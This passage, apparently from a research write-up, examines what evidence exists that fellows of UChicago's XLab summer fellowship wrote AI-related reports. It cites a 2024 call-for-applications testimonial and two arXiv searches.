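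In 2023, at least one fellow wrote a report that dealt with AI. In a testimonial in XLab's 2024 call for applications, *Applications open UChicago XLab Summer Research Fellowship*, a former fellow credits conversations with the other fellows for the understanding of AI "that I needed to write my research report". It is unclear from the testimonial whether the report was about policy or something more technical.

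Two searches of arXiv found no AI policy paper that names XLab. This is weak evidence that none exists, because policy researchers often publish through think tanks, journals or their own institutions.

XLab offered the example papers in the same call to show the kind of research it wanted, not as past projects by fellows.
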